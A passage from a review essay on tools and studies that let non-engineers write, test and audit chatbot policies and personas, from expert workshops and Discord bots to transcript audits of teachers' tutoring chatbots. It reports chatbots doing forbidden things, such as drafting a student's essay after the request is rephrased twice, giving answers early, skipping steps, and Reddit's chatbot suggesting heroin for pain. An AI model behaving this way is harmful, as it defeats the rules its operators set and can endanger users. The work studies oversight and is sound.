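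In a test, the model matched cases to concepts with 85.8% accuracy, and its labels were about as consistent as those of human labelers. That accuracy may still be too low for situations that rarely occur. Suppose students encourage the patient in 50 of 1,000 messages, and the model misclassifies 14.2% of messages both with and without encouragement. It would correctly flag about 43 of the 50, but would also wrongly flag about 135 of the other 950. Three-quarters of the patient's hesitant replies would come at the wrong moment. The actual error rates may differ between the two kinds of message, so the counselor would need to read some of the flagged cases to find out.

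Twelve AI safety experts at Apple tried Policy Projector on data they already knew. They wrote rules against assuming a person's gender and against repeating hurtful names in a summary. They also noticed that blocking violent content could hide a physical threat from the person who most needed to know about it. The study is good evidence that the map helps specialists find gaps in a policy, but it doesn't show that a counselor or a moderator could use it. An engineer would probably have to collect and load the cases for them.

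### Drafting rules as a group

Over 15 weeks from January to April 2024, OpenAI and several outside researchers held 19 online workshops to draft rules for how a model should respond to questions about mental health. Feng, Kuo and colleagues observed the workshops, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes each, for *PolicyPad* (2025). Nine experts took part, eight with doctorates in clinical psychology and one with a master's degree. They sorted sample user messages into categories, then proposed, merged and voted on rules in a shared spreadsheet.

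The experts had their best discussions when they looked at example conversations. After reading about a user with dark thoughts, one expert wanted the model to ask how severe the thoughts were and how long they had lasted. Another suggested asking users to rate how safe they felt from 0 to 10. A third wanted the model to ask what the user could afford to pay for therapy, so that it could refer them to a suitable service. The experts enjoyed working together and often heard ideas that had not occurred to them.

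The experts could not see what their rules did. For example, they agreed that the model should never minimize a user's feelings. A therapist can sometimes do this helpfully, but the experts thought a model would have difficulty identifying when to do so. Nobody checked how a model behaved under the rule. The experts could use public chatbots during the workshops, but the researchers never saw anyone test a rule on one. The experts also spent a lot of time on exact wording, which a model could have edited later.

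Feng and colleagues designed PolicyPad to fill this gap, and the experts tried early versions in the last three workshops. PolicyPad looks like an ordinary shared document. The group writes its policy in the middle, and the software passes the text to a model, Llama 3.3, as a system prompt. Each member also has a private panel of sample conversations. There they can ask for a new reply under the current policy or continue a conversation. When someone saves the policy, the software generates new replies for every sample conversation, which makes it harder to judge a rule by a single case.

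Members can bring a conversation into the document and edit the model's reply together. Another model then suggests a rule that would have produced a reply closer to theirs, much as ConstitutionMaker does with a rewrite. The document also lists a few standards for a good policy, such as clear wording and a basis in professional practice. The software flags any standard the policy may not meet, and the group can overrule it.

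The researchers tested PolicyPad with 22 experts, 10 in mental health and 12 in law, in eight groups of two to four. Five of the mental health experts had taken part in the earlier workshops. Each group wrote two parts of a policy, one on conversational tone and one on firm limits on the model's behavior, with 25 minutes for each. They wrote one part with PolicyPad and the other with a simpler system, which had the same shared editor and the same model in a side panel but lacked the built-in conversations, the list of standards and the suggested rules. The researchers varied which system groups used first and which part they wrote with it.

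The researchers scored novelty by comparing every rule with OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, and principles from an earlier study with legal experts. GPT-4.1 assessed each rule under three definitions of novelty, and only rules that met all three remained candidates. Two of the researchers then made the final decision using relevant passages from the existing documents. They agreed only moderately at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, and discussed their differences. They still disagreed on two rules, which they counted as not novel.

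By this measure, 40 of the rules written with PolicyPad were novel (51.9%), compared with 10 of those written with the simpler system (18.2%). These percentages imply that the groups wrote about 77 rules with PolicyPad and about 55 with the simpler system.

Many of the new rules specified when the model should refer users to a human professional. One mental health group wanted a referral as soon as a conversation turned to treatments such as exposure therapy. A legal group wanted one when a user needed to share confidential information, and another proposed that the model answer "what can I do" questions but leave "what should I do" to a lawyer.

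Other new rules described procedures. Three groups wanted the model to warn users early that the conversation might not be confidential. Another wanted it to provide crisis services with little surrounding text. Several rules required the model to collect basic facts before helping. In a legal case, for example, it had to ask where the user lived. In other cases, it had to ask how long a problem had lasted and what the person had already tried. Professionals know such details from practice, and general rulebooks tend to leave them out.

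After the sessions, experts rated policies from another group in their own field. They typically gave 4 out of 5 both for covering important considerations and for how much they agreed with the policy, with no significant difference between the two systems. The study therefore offers evidence that PolicyPad helped groups think of different rules, but not that other experts thought the policies were better. Only eight groups took part, so a few inventive ones could account for much of the difference in novelty.

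Some of the new ideas may also have come from the software. The experts accepted every rule it suggested, including some they thought weren't quite right. One said even an imperfect suggestion gave the group ideas for other rules. Accepting imperfect rules does little harm in a workshop, where people can revise them. But students in the shopping assistant study also submitted nearly all their AI-drafted reports unchanged, so an operator shouldn't assume that an expert has thought through every sentence she accepts.

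Another drawback of working in groups was that members rarely challenged each other directly, perhaps out of politeness. A vote could bring out more disagreement, and some online communities do vote on rules for their bots. The disagreements that did come up were about basic matters. Mental health experts differed on whether the model should act like a therapist at all, and legal experts differed on whether it should suggest next steps to users. Several of the lawyers also doubted that their profession's ethical rules could apply to software. One pointed out that if the rules did apply, the model could not even begin to suggest answers.

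### From the workshop to the persona

The experts who used PolicyPad could see the model's replies change as they edited. Near the end of one session, a legal expert was satisfied that the model was doing everything the group had discussed. Seeing the replies was a great improvement on the OpenAI workshops, but it didn't measure how often the model obeyed the rules. Each task began with five sample conversations, and the experts wrote many of their rules in response to those same conversations. If the model breaks a rule in one out of ten conversations where it applies, a group that checks five such conversations has only a 41% chance of seeing it happen. The experts could add conversations of their own, but they had little time to do so in 25 minutes.

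The researchers chose Llama 3.3 partly because it had no detailed behavior policy trained into it beyond basic safety limits. A commercial model may already behave in ways that agree or conflict with an expert's rule, so the group would have to repeat the test on the model the operator uses.

The studies also differ in who could adopt a rule. In the Stanford study, the counselor's rule went straight into the simulated patient's system prompt without anyone else's approval. The mental health experts who met with OpenAI could draft rules for the company's models, but only the company could decide whether to use them. Feng and colleagues do not report that OpenAI adopted any. They describe the policies from their own sessions as rough prototypes for gathering experts' views, and leave it to later research to turn them into something a company could use.

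They suggest that professional bodies such as the American Psychological Association could hold drafting sessions at their conferences, perhaps with AI developers. This would bring in more experts and let them continue the work over time, but the developers would still make the final decisions. Experts and developers can also have different interests. A therapist who writes rules that reproduce her own methods may help build a cheaper substitute for herself, and several groups wrote rules to keep the model from imitating a professional. A company that sells a therapist persona would have a commercial reason to reject those rules.

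## A field trial with online communities that run their own bots

A Discord community can adopt a new rule for its bot without any company's approval, but its members often have no way to make the bot follow it. In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how communities get their bots. Most look for a ready-made bot that roughly suits them and accept the few settings its developer offers. A community can also ask a developer for a custom bot, but an earlier study of more than 2,000 requests on Reddit found that developers from outside a community often struggled to understand what it wanted. These developers also tend to leave once the bot works, so they never see how it affects the group.

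A member who can program knows the community better than an outsider, but everyone else depends on that person's judgment. On Wikipedia, technically skilled volunteers unintentionally discouraged new contributors by building bots to undo suspected vandalism.

Moderators can usually change a bot's behavior only through the settings its developer provides. Koala, a research chatbot that joins group discussions on Slack, has four settings, one of which controls how readily it speaks up. A moderator could use a setting like this to make a bot speak less often, but not to keep it out of a specific old argument.

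Kuo and colleagues built Botender so that members of a Discord server could write their bot's instructions together, without code. Only the server's admins can install it, and they decide who else may work on it.

### From a proposal to a working task

Botender divides a bot's instructions into tasks, each with a trigger that describes when the bot should respond and an action that describes what it should do. Suppose the moderator whose bot restarted a feud by explaining some community history wants to prevent a repeat. On Botender's website, she proposes a task with the trigger "when someone mentions the old feud" and the action "cheerfully change the subject". She can first test it in a playground, where she types messages that nobody on the server sees.

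When she submits the proposal, Botender announces it in a channel on the server and opens a discussion thread there. The proposal page shows cases that the software has generated. Each contains an invented message in one of the server's channels and the reply the bot would give under the new task. Members vote the replies up or down, discuss them in the thread and add cases of their own.

Members can also revise the task. Before saving a revision, they must test it on the saved cases and a new set of generated ones, and vote on at least one. Rerunning the saved cases can reveal that a new wording has broken something that used to work, which people often miss when they write prompts on their own. By default, a proposal needs three upvotes before anyone can deploy it, and people must rate at least one saved case before they vote.

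Once the task is live, a language model (GPT-4.1) compares each new message with all the triggers and picks the one task that fits best, or none. It gets the message and the channel's name, but not the rest of the conversation. The model then receives the chosen task's action in a separate request and writes a reply. The reply appears on Discord with the task's name, so a member who dislikes it can tell which instruction to revise.

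The design makes it harder to give a bot a consistent character. The model receives only one action when it writes a reply, so a community that wants the same personality everywhere has to describe it in every task.

### The faults that the generated cases target

Botender generates cases to expose three common faults in prompts. One is ambiguous wording. The moderator has a particular dispute in mind when writing "the old feud", but the model has only the phrase and might change the subject whenever two members argue about a film. Members can also agree on a phrase, such as Kuo and colleagues' example of "inappropriate language", and then discover from the cases that they meant different things by it.

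The trigger's wording can also be too narrow. If the moderator rewrites it as a list of names and dates, the bot may miss a message that refers to the feud by a nickname. Lists of banned words have the same weakness, and can also catch legitimate uses of a word.

A task can also work as written and still harm the community. For example, a newcomer who innocently asks about the server's history and gets a remark about the weather may not ask anything again. The software checks for such unintended effects by looking for wording that could discourage people from contributing, make enforcement seem unfair or put off new members.

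For each fault, the model picks a suspect phrase and writes a message that should expose the problem. The bot answers the message, and the model checks whether the exchange demonstrates the fault. From all the cases that pass, it then selects the five most likely to make people reconsider the instructions.

Kuo and colleagues tested this method on 90 people with experience of online communities. Each person reviewed one of nine tasks, with five test cases from Botender and five standard ones from a model that was simply asked for test cases. Participants did not know which set was which. They agreed more strongly that Botender's cases revealed ways to improve the instructions (an average of 4.1 versus 3.5) and that people might disagree about the bot's reply (3.9 versus 3.2). Most also chose Botender's set as more revealing. One participant said the standard cases showed the bot "doing its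 job correctly".

The comparison favored Botender because the researchers picked the nine tasks to represent the same three faults, three for each, so it doesn't show how often the software would cast needless doubt on a sound instruction. The participants also had no stake in the bots and were guessing whether other people would disagree. Nobody rewrote the instructions, so the study didn't measure whether the cases led to better bots.

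### Five days on six servers

The researchers then recruited 31 active members and admins from six Discord servers to use Botender for five days.

| Community | Members | Participants | Proposals | Saved cases | Deployed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close friends | 5 | 5 | 32 | 166 | 18 |
| Fans of an indie band | 17 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Research lab | 27 | 6 | 23 | 204 | 10 |
| Gaming offshoot of a larger community | 50 | 6 | 37 | 183 | 17 |
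| Friends who socialize and play games | 66 | 5 | 28 | 165 | 16 |
| Student hackathon organization | 429 | 6 | 14 | 68 | 4 |
| Total | 594 | 31 | 137 | 800 | 69 |

Many tasks were specific to the community. The lab's bot explained where the lab was and how to request access. The band's fans wanted their bot to give newcomers a sassy but morose welcome, to suit the band's sad country songs. One group of friends had their bot answer angry messages as an old cowboy calming his horse.

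Participants gave an average rating of 6.10 out of 7 when asked whether the bot reflected their community's needs, norms and culture. They rated the cases 6.31 for revealing possible improvements and 5.45 for bringing out differences of opinion. They said 59% of their revisions responded to a specific case and 37% to a general issue. One participant realized from the cases that some triggers weren't detailed enough. Members of the gaming offshoot were divided over a task that mentioned religion, but agreed to deploy it after the cases showed that the bot handled the subject appropriately.

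The totals are a poor measure of how much people would use Botender by choice. Each participant received $100 and had to create or edit a proposal every day, and each group had to deploy at least three tasks. Five of the 69 deployed tasks are copies of a greeting that comes with Botender. Not counting that greeting, the band's fans and the hackathon organizers each deployed the minimum of three. The number of saved cases is inflated too, because the software saves a generated case when someone votes on it, and people had to vote before they could save a revision.

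The fit rating came from the people who had designed the bots. Kuo and colleagues do not report an analysis of what the bots posted, and no group worked without the generated cases for comparison. Their list of deployed tasks suggests that some bots could not do what their designers wanted. The bots handled one message at a time and had no memory, yet the deployed tasks included remembering the details of members' plans, summarizing the previous day's messages, and acting like a monkey for the next five messages. A member who asked the bot when to meet could have received an invented time. The generated cases were unlikely to expose these problems, because the software is designed to leave out cases that require abilities the bot lacks.

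Tasks could also conflict. The gaming offshoot had one task that answered positive messages with an uplifting proverb and another that answered "overly positive" ones with hostile remarks about the futility of it all. The model could pick only one, so the reply a cheerful member got depended on whether the model classed the message as "overly" positive. Botender did not check for such conflicts, and participants asked for cases that would reveal them.

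Seeing a bad reply also didn't always stop a group from deploying a task. One of the close friends said the group hesitated over a "gaslighting bot" after seeing it dismiss people's feelings, but the list of deployed tasks includes one called "gaslight", which instructs the bot to call upset users unreasonable. Another of the group's tasks has the bot answer half of all messages about mental health with "It is what it is". These may have been jokes that everyone understood, since all five members of the server took part.

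On the other servers, most people had no such chance to object. Across all six, 563 of the 594 members did not help design the bots, and the researchers did not survey them. On the hackathon server, three upvotes were enough to change a bot for 429 people. The high rating for fit therefore shows that a few active members liked the bots they had made, which is weaker evidence than community approval.

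Letting more people vote could create other problems. One participant thought the system would be hard to use if many more people made proposals. The only participant who did not want to keep Botender was an admin who objected to needing other people's votes to remove a task. Admins can lower the threshold to one vote, but then one person can also deploy a task alone. A community might do better to require several votes to add a task and only one to suspend it.

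### Settling disagreements with cases

When members split over one of the bot's replies, they may disagree about what it should do or only about how to word the instruction. *PolicyCraft* (2024) describes a website that Kuo and several of the same colleagues had built earlier to separate these questions. Members discuss and vote on whether a specific action should be allowed, regardless of what the current rules permit. They then use these judgments to criticize and revise the rules or propose new ones.

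The approach resembles what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their general principles and their judgments about particular cases in light of each other until they fit. The most useful cases are those where the group's judgment conflicts with its rule or where members disagree with one another.

The Discord moderator could start by asking members whether the bot should ever explain the feud to a newcomer who asks. If members split evenly, no rewording of the trigger will satisfy them all, and they need a compromise. If they agree on the answer but the bot gets it wrong, they can concentrate on the wording. However, PolicyCraft deals with rules about what people may do, and community members write its cases by hand. Botender's generated cases can raise situations nobody has thought of and show how the bot would respond.

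*Wikibench* (2024) describes a related system in which Wikipedia editors together select and label examples for evaluating AI. In a field study, the resulting datasets recorded where editors agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Botender's summary of votes loses some of this information, because it counts a reply as "good" whether members approve it by three votes to two or by five to none. If a new model departs from a unanimous judgment, it has probably made a mistake, but if the judgment passed by only one vote, its reply may only match the minority's view.

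Botender attaches saved cases to a proposal, which closes when the group deploys it. A shared dataset could also keep all the cases in one place after their proposals close, which would make it easier to repeat the tests when the model changes.

Cases can also help new moderators learn a community's standards. In March 2026, Reddit was introducing a training queue where new moderators practice on real examples from their community. Experienced moderators can attach explanations of difficult decisions, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

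### AI features that the platform introduces

Discord admins can refuse a bot like Botender by not installing it. Reddit itself has added AI features to its communities, and moderators' control over them varies.

Reddit moderators have considerable control over Rules Hub, which uses a language model to judge whether a post or comment violates the intent of a community's rule. It has no persona, but moderators face the same questions about whether it understands their instructions. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) reports that the tool is optional and that moderators decide whether it flags suspected violations for review or removes them automatically. Hutchinson's *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (2026) reports that they can also choose which rules it enforces, preview the results and inspect a log. In principle, moderators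 can use these controls to see, change and check its decisions without an engineer's help.

Moderators may not always be able to refuse Rules Hub. Reddit plans for it and two other tools to eventually take over enforcement from Automod, an older program that mostly relies on keywords and patterns that moderators maintain. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Reddit has promised to leave existing arrangements alone until it has tested the replacements with moderators. In *Reddit mods*, a newsletter item, Scott reports one moderator's complaint that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their community's eight rules. Reddit's vice president of community conceded that the tool was "not even close" to replacing Automod. The complaint shows why a moderator might want to keep Automod, though it can't show how well Rules Hub works in other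 communities.

Moderators had much less power over Reddit Answers, a chatbot that Reddit built into its app. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* describes a user who was reading a thread in a family medicine community when the app suggested a related AI answer about managing pain without opioids. The answer recommended kratom, an herbal extract that the Mayo Clinic calls "unsafe and ineffective". The chatbot also suggested heroin for pain. The community's moderators could not opt out of showing these answers beside its posts, where readers might assume the community had approved them.

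An off switch gives moderators some control, but they have to know about it. In March 2026, Reddit began promoting small communities in the feeds of larger, related ones. PiunikaWeb reports that the feature was on by default and moderators could turn it off in their settings. Several moderators objected that Reddit should have asked them first.

Moderators have more freedom to restrict AI-generated material that their own members post. *AI Rules?* (2024) found that the number of Reddit communities with rules about such material had almost doubled in a year, though these rules were still uncommon. *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English* (Velasco, 2026) reports that Reddit's open source community banned projects coded with AI in October 2026. But moderators can't use these rules, which govern what members post, to switch off an AI feature that Reddit adds to the page.

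Communities that have found or built a bot they like may also have to rebuild it, because Reddit is moving outside apps and bots to its own Developer Platform. *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026) quotes a staff announcement that Reddit will start cutting off apps on January 12, 2027 if their developers have not registered or been in touch. The remaining access through the old public interface ends in March 2027. If the volunteer who wrote a community's bot has lost interest by then, the moderators will need to find another programmer or do without the bot.

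## Transcripts of deployed chatbots compared with their instructions

An overseer who can't program can still find out how often a chatbot follows its instructions if she has access to the conversation log. She lists what the instructions require and forbid, reads each conversation, and counts the times the chatbot breaks them.

The rate at which a chatbot breaks a rule depends on what the auditor divides the number of violations by. Suppose a tutoring chatbot is told to explain a problem only after asking what the student has tried. In a log of 100 conversations, 40 include a problem, and the chatbot skips the question in 20 of those. It breaks the rule in 20% of all conversations but in 50% of those where the rule applies. Researchers have counted departures from instructions per conversation, per chatbot and per reply, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

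### Teachers' chatbots in use

*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots made by college and university teachers with the prompts the teachers wrote for them. The teachers were taking an online course on AI in education and built their chatbots on Playlab, a nonprofit website where people create a chatbot by writing a system prompt. The collection has 217 chatbots by 85 teachers. Only 35 count as deployed, meaning the teacher had published the chatbot and at least one anonymous visitor had used it. These 35 had 900 conversations with their intended users, mostly students. Their prompts had a median length of 500 words, and 32 of the 35 had at least one attached file.

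When the researchers exported the data, 30 of the deployed chatbots ran on Claude models and five on GPT models. Across the whole collection, nearly all the Claude chatbots used Sonnet 4.6 and nearly all the GPT ones used GPT-5.4, both released in 2026. But the conversations go back to February 2025, so the earlier ones must have run on older models. The collection also has only one version of each prompt. If a teacher added a step in March, the chatbot may wrongly appear to have skipped it in January's conversations.

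The researchers defined 29 kinds of failure, and one conversation could contain several. Two researchers independently labeled 45 randomly chosen conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. They then settled their disagreements, revised the definitions and gave the revised version to an LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge's kappa with the agreed human labels was 0.85. That is good agreement, but the judge was tested on the same 45 conversations that had helped shape the definitions, not on new ones. A single kappa for all 29 failures can also hide poor agreement on one of them.

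In 53.8% of the 900 conversations, the chatbots skipped a step that the prompt required. They did something the prompt explicitly forbade in 16.6% and gave incorrect content in 10.1%. A teacher who checked only the facts would have missed most of the problems. One example of a forbidden action in the researchers' codebook is writing a full draft of a student's essay after the student rephrases the request twice, when the chatbot was instructed never to write the essay.

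The list includes failures other than disobedience. In 33.4% of conversations, the chatbot didn't explain at the start what it could do, and in 37.1% it gave too much information or asked too many questions at once. The judge could mark these as failures even if the teacher's prompt didn't mention them, so they may be faults in the prompt as much as in the model.

The figure for skipped steps may also be too high because a conversation can end before the chatbot reaches a required step. For example, the step may be a closing summary, and a student may ask for a due date and leave before the chatbot can sum up. Of the conversations, 28% consisted of a single exchange. The published definition does not specify how to treat a step that a conversation never reached.

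A few chatbots also dominate the averages, so a teacher can't tell from them which problems her own chatbot has. The five most popular account for 56.4% of the conversations. Chatbots gave away answers too early in 8.6% of all conversations, or about 77, but roughly 61 of these came from one physics tutor, which did it in more than half of its conversations. The opposite fault, asking guiding questions when the student needed a plain answer, occurred in about 51 conversations, about 41 of them with two writing coaches.

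The teachers had tried out their chatbots, and most of their conversations with the deployed ones took place before the first student arrived. But the teachers' conversations lasted a median of 1.3 minutes, compared with 3.2 minutes for students, and the teachers wrote shorter messages.

Riahi and colleagues examined what such quick tests can reveal. In their workshops, 27 middle school teachers spent about an hour building and testing chatbots. GPT-5.6 Sol then rated the chatbots' replies to the teachers' test messages, after which the researchers gave each chatbot an overall pass or fail on four criteria. Of the 27 chatbots, 24 (88.9%) passed for answering the question, 22 (81.5%) for matching the character and tone the teacher had described, 19 (70.4%) for following the rules and 16 (59.3%) for serving the stated purpose.

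A reply that followed most of the rules, but not all, could pass. The score for purpose may be low partly because a single reply can seldom serve a broad goal such as "encourage critical thinking". With only 27 chatbots, even if they were a random sample of many, the true pass rate for rules could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 84%.

Still, the order of the scores gives people reason to be careful about judging a persona by its manner. A chatbot can sound like the patient, encouraging tutor a teacher asked for and still give away answers. One teacher who had told the chatbot not to do this compared two models and found that "the one model gave the answer and the other didn't." Both models had the same rule, so its wording alone cannot explain the failure.

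### An attempt at repair

Liu and colleagues tried to fix the six most common failures without changing the teachers' prompts, by writing software that adds instructions around them. The chatbot introduces itself before the student writes anything. For each reply, the software then adds six instructions, one for each failure. For example, the instruction against asking too much limits the chatbot to requesting one piece of information or one small action per reply.

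The software also has the model list what the teacher's prompt requires the student to do, with an exact quotation to support each item. A program checks that each quotation appears in the prompt, which catches invented quotations, though the model can still misinterpret a real one. The list accompanies every later message so that the model can compare it with what the student has done so far.

The researchers tested the software on the ten most popular chatbots. They recruited 200 US college students through Prolific, a site for finding paid study participants, and randomly assigned half to the original chatbots and half to the repaired ones. Each participant played the part of the chatbot's intended user for at least three minutes. The table compares the results with those from the 900 real conversations.

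| Failure | Real conversations | Trial, original chatbots | Trial, repaired chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skipped a required step | 53.8% | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Did not explain what it could do | 33.4% | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Too much information at once | 27.1% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Too many questions at once | 21.1% | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Did something forbidden | 16.6% | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Incorrect content | 10.1% | 10.3% | 2.1% |
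| Gave the answer too early (not targeted) | 8.6% | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| Asked guiding questions when the student needed an answer (not targeted) | 5.7% | 17.5% | 0.8% |

After the repair, the average number of target failures per conversation fell by 65%, from 1.406 to 0.489. The repair was much better at making the chatbots say less than at making them follow a teacher's lesson plan. Nearly two-thirds of the drop came from the two kinds of overload and only about 13% from skipped steps, even though the list of student tasks was meant to prevent skipped steps. They made up about two-thirds of the target failures that remained.

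Early answers rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. Liu and colleagues suspect that instructions to ask less and stop over-guiding led the chatbots to answer sooner. With only 100 people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance, but a teacher whose main rule is "don't give the answer" should check for early answers before adopting the repair.

The trial favored the repair because the researchers wrote the six instructions to prevent the failures they had defined for the judge, and the same judge then scored the result. The score did not measure the students' learning or their opinions of the chatbots. The participants were also acting, and might have behaved differently if they had needed help with a real assignment.

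Researchers built the repair, so it is not evidence that teachers could have built it. A teacher could paste the six plain-English instructions into her own prompt, but the software that extracts the students' tasks requires an engineer. The researchers tested all the parts together, so a teacher who copied only the instructions could not know how much of the benefit to expect.

### Rules about amounts and rules about manner

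Some rules set a limit that anyone can check, such as a maximum number of sentences, while others describe a manner, such as being warm without being too agreeable. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a 2027 conference paper by Nepal, Soh and colleagues, examined both kinds in a chatbot that helped young adults think about their careers.

The conversations came from a 2025 randomized trial that compared the chatbot with a written journaling form, first among students and then in a larger national sample. Participants used one or the other for four days. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Students found the chatbot repetitive, so the trial's researchers rewrote its system prompt before the national study. This let Nepal and colleagues compare the same model's behavior under two sets of instructions. They labeled all 17,930 turns, including 9,317 from the chatbot, using language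 models they had checked against two human coders.

| Behavior | Student study: instruction and result | National study: instruction and result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies of at most two sentences | Avoid long responses: 24% of replies | Use one or two sentences: 72% |
| Replies with several questions | Ask only one question at a time: 39% | No such rule: 42% |
| Replies with advice | Offer suggestions: 20% | No mention of advice: 8% |
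| Replies with praise or reassurance | Praise only when it seems necessary: 84% | Do not "automatically validate everything": 52% |
| Replies that challenge the user | No mention of challenging: 1.1% | Ask "gently challenging" questions: 1.2% |

Chatbots followed countable rules better overall, but not all of them. The explicit length limit made replies much shorter, and the scripted ending appeared in 97% or 98% of sessions. But the rule to ask one question at a time seems to have had no effect. Another rule in the student study required at least 15 user responses per session, but only 7% of sessions reached that number. Nepal and colleagues conclude that the chatbot followed only rules that people could check, but did not follow all of them.

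The chatbots in the *EduWild* trial had a similar rule about asking one thing at a time, and the problem almost disappeared. They mostly ran on newer models, and their rule was longer and covered tricks such as packing several requests into one question, so either difference could explain the better result. The *EduWild* judge also counted only cases where the student left questions unanswered, while Nepal and colleagues counted every reply that called for two or more answers.

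The rule about challenging users seems to have failed almost completely. In the national study, the chatbot challenged users in 1.2% of its 6,935 replies, or about 80 times. 55% of participants were never challenged in up to four sessions, and the rate was no higher than in the student study, where the prompt had not asked for challenges. These two findings are stronger evidence than the low percentage itself, because the prompt did not say how often to challenge users, and a good career coach might do so only once or twice a session.

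The exact figure is uncertain because people disagree about what counts as a challenge. The two human coders agreed on 93 of 100 replies, but their kappa was only 0.34, which implies that both saw a challenge in only two or three replies and they disagreed about seven. The model that labeled the rest of the log was therefore validated on very few clear examples. A broader definition would have produced a higher rate, though probably in both studies.

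The fall in praise from 84% to 52% suggests that firmer wording can change a chatbot's manner, but the participants and the rest of the prompt also differed, so something else may have caused the fall. It is also hard to tell whether the 52% breaks the rule, because a chatbot that praises half of what a person says is not validating "everything", and about 40% of the praise in the human-coded sample was a brief opener such as "Great".

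Nepal and colleagues based a better test on the word "automatically" by checking whether the rate of praise depended on what people said. The rate hardly changed, staying between 48% and 57% whether the user was exploring options, describing a problem, changing a plan or typing a few words. It rose to 67% only after the user had committed to something. An overseer could test an AI tutor the same way by comparing how often it praises right and wrong answers.

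### When a chatbot follows a harmful rule

A chatbot can follow its instructions and still do harm. In the career trial, people who used the chatbot were afterward slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful about them than people who used the journaling form. Nepal and colleagues searched the conversations for behavior that might explain this.

People who received more praise were more doubtful at the end, but they had also been more doubtful at the start, and the link disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this. The script told the chatbot to get each participant to settle on a goal, an obstacle, a strategy and a set of steps. In the national study, it made an average of 10.1 requests for such decisions per person. People who received more of these requests reported more doubt at the end, even after adjustment for their initial doubt, age and gender. An increase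 of one standard deviation in requests was associated with an increase of 0.25 standard deviations in doubt.

The conversations suggest how this could happen. Participants answered 1,145 requests to choose between options, but did not choose in 15% of cases, often because they wanted to combine the options. The chatbot almost always asked again, and just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment. Participants worded these commitments less firmly than their others, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The journaling form had asked for the same decisions but accepted any answer without asking again.

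This doesn't prove that the requests caused the doubt. The trial randomly assigned people to the chatbot or the form, but it didn't randomize how many requests each person received. Because the chatbot asked again when people hesitated, an indecisive person would receive more requests and might have ended up doubtful anyway. Adjusting for initial doubt removes only part of this problem. The link was also the only one of 32 that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and it is based on 107 people. In the smaller student study, it was weaker and could have been due to chance. The researchers had predicted that people under more pressure would also keep more career options open and feel more torn by other people's opinions, but they found no good evidence of either.

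A trial that randomly limited some chatbots to one request per decision could settle the matter. Meanwhile, an operator could easily adopt that limit and treat "I'm not sure" as an answer. The script called for decisions, so an audit that only checked whether the chatbot followed it would have found nothing wrong. Someone also has to judge whether the script's rules are good.

### Characters that fade and characters that distract

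Chatbots can also follow their rules less consistently as a conversation goes on. In the national career study, 82% of the chatbot's early replies stayed within the two-sentence limit, but only 62% did after the fifteenth turn. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) measured how whole characters change over 100 turns.

Researchers had three older models answer the same messages with a sarcastic persona, a cold persona and no persona. The cold persona had to stay helpful but distant, without empathy or flattery. The messages came from 100 scripts about entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health, each with 100 user turns. An LLM judge rated the resulting 90,000 replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as empathy and rudeness.

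The table shows how far each persona's ratings were from those of the same model without a persona. A smaller number means the persona is closer to the model's ordinary manner.

| Model | Sarcastic persona, early → late turns | Cold persona, early → late turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 → 1.16 | 2.71 → 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 → 1.12 | 2.61 → 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 → 3.65 | 2.97 → 2.51 |

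The sarcastic persona lost about 60% of its distance from normal in two of the models but only 4% in Gemini. The cold persona lost between 15% and 28% of that distance in all three. Both personas faded faster in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health than in conversations about entertainment.

Another model wrote the user messages in this experiment in advance, so they could not react to an insult or a cold reply. Real users might speed up the drift by being friendly or slow it down by joining in the sarcasm. Newer models may also stay in character better. But Gemini differed so much from the others that an operator can't assume a persona will last as long after switching models.

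An overseer who chats with a persona for only ten minutes sees it when it is following its instructions most closely. This hardly matters for many of the teachers' chatbots, whose conversations had a median of seven messages. It matters much more for a companion chatbot, or for a simulated patient who must stay reserved for an hour while a student is kind to them. An operator may be able to insert the character's instructions again partway through the conversation, which some of the research reviewed by Neumann and colleagues recommends.

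A strong character can also interfere with other rules. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares requests in which real users asked a model to answer in a role with versions of the same requests without the role. One pair asked for help predicting infections in patients with brain or spinal injuries, and only one version added "as a data scientist". Both versions contained the same rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly eight sentences and ending with a certain phrase.

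All eight models broke these rules more often when they had a role. GPT-5.4 followed them fully in 78% of cases without a role and 58% with one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 75% to 58%. The drop ranged from 17 to 30 percentage points, and longer answers did not cause it. Compliance fell more for rules about a reply's content than for rules about its form.

The roles also had benefits. For six of the eight models, an LLM judge found the answers clearly more expert with a role. With the data scientist role, for example, the model warned that the usual treatment with fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury. But the answers were also longer and more confident, which gave the models more opportunities to cite statistics and institutions that nothing in the conversation supported.

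In this experiment, the role was a phrase in a user's request, and a simulated user continued each conversation for a few turns. A full persona in a system prompt might have a smaller or larger effect. A teacher who turns a plain homework helper into "Professor Owl" would still be wise to retest its old rules, because the new character may make it worse at following them.

### Telling a bad rule from a disobedient model

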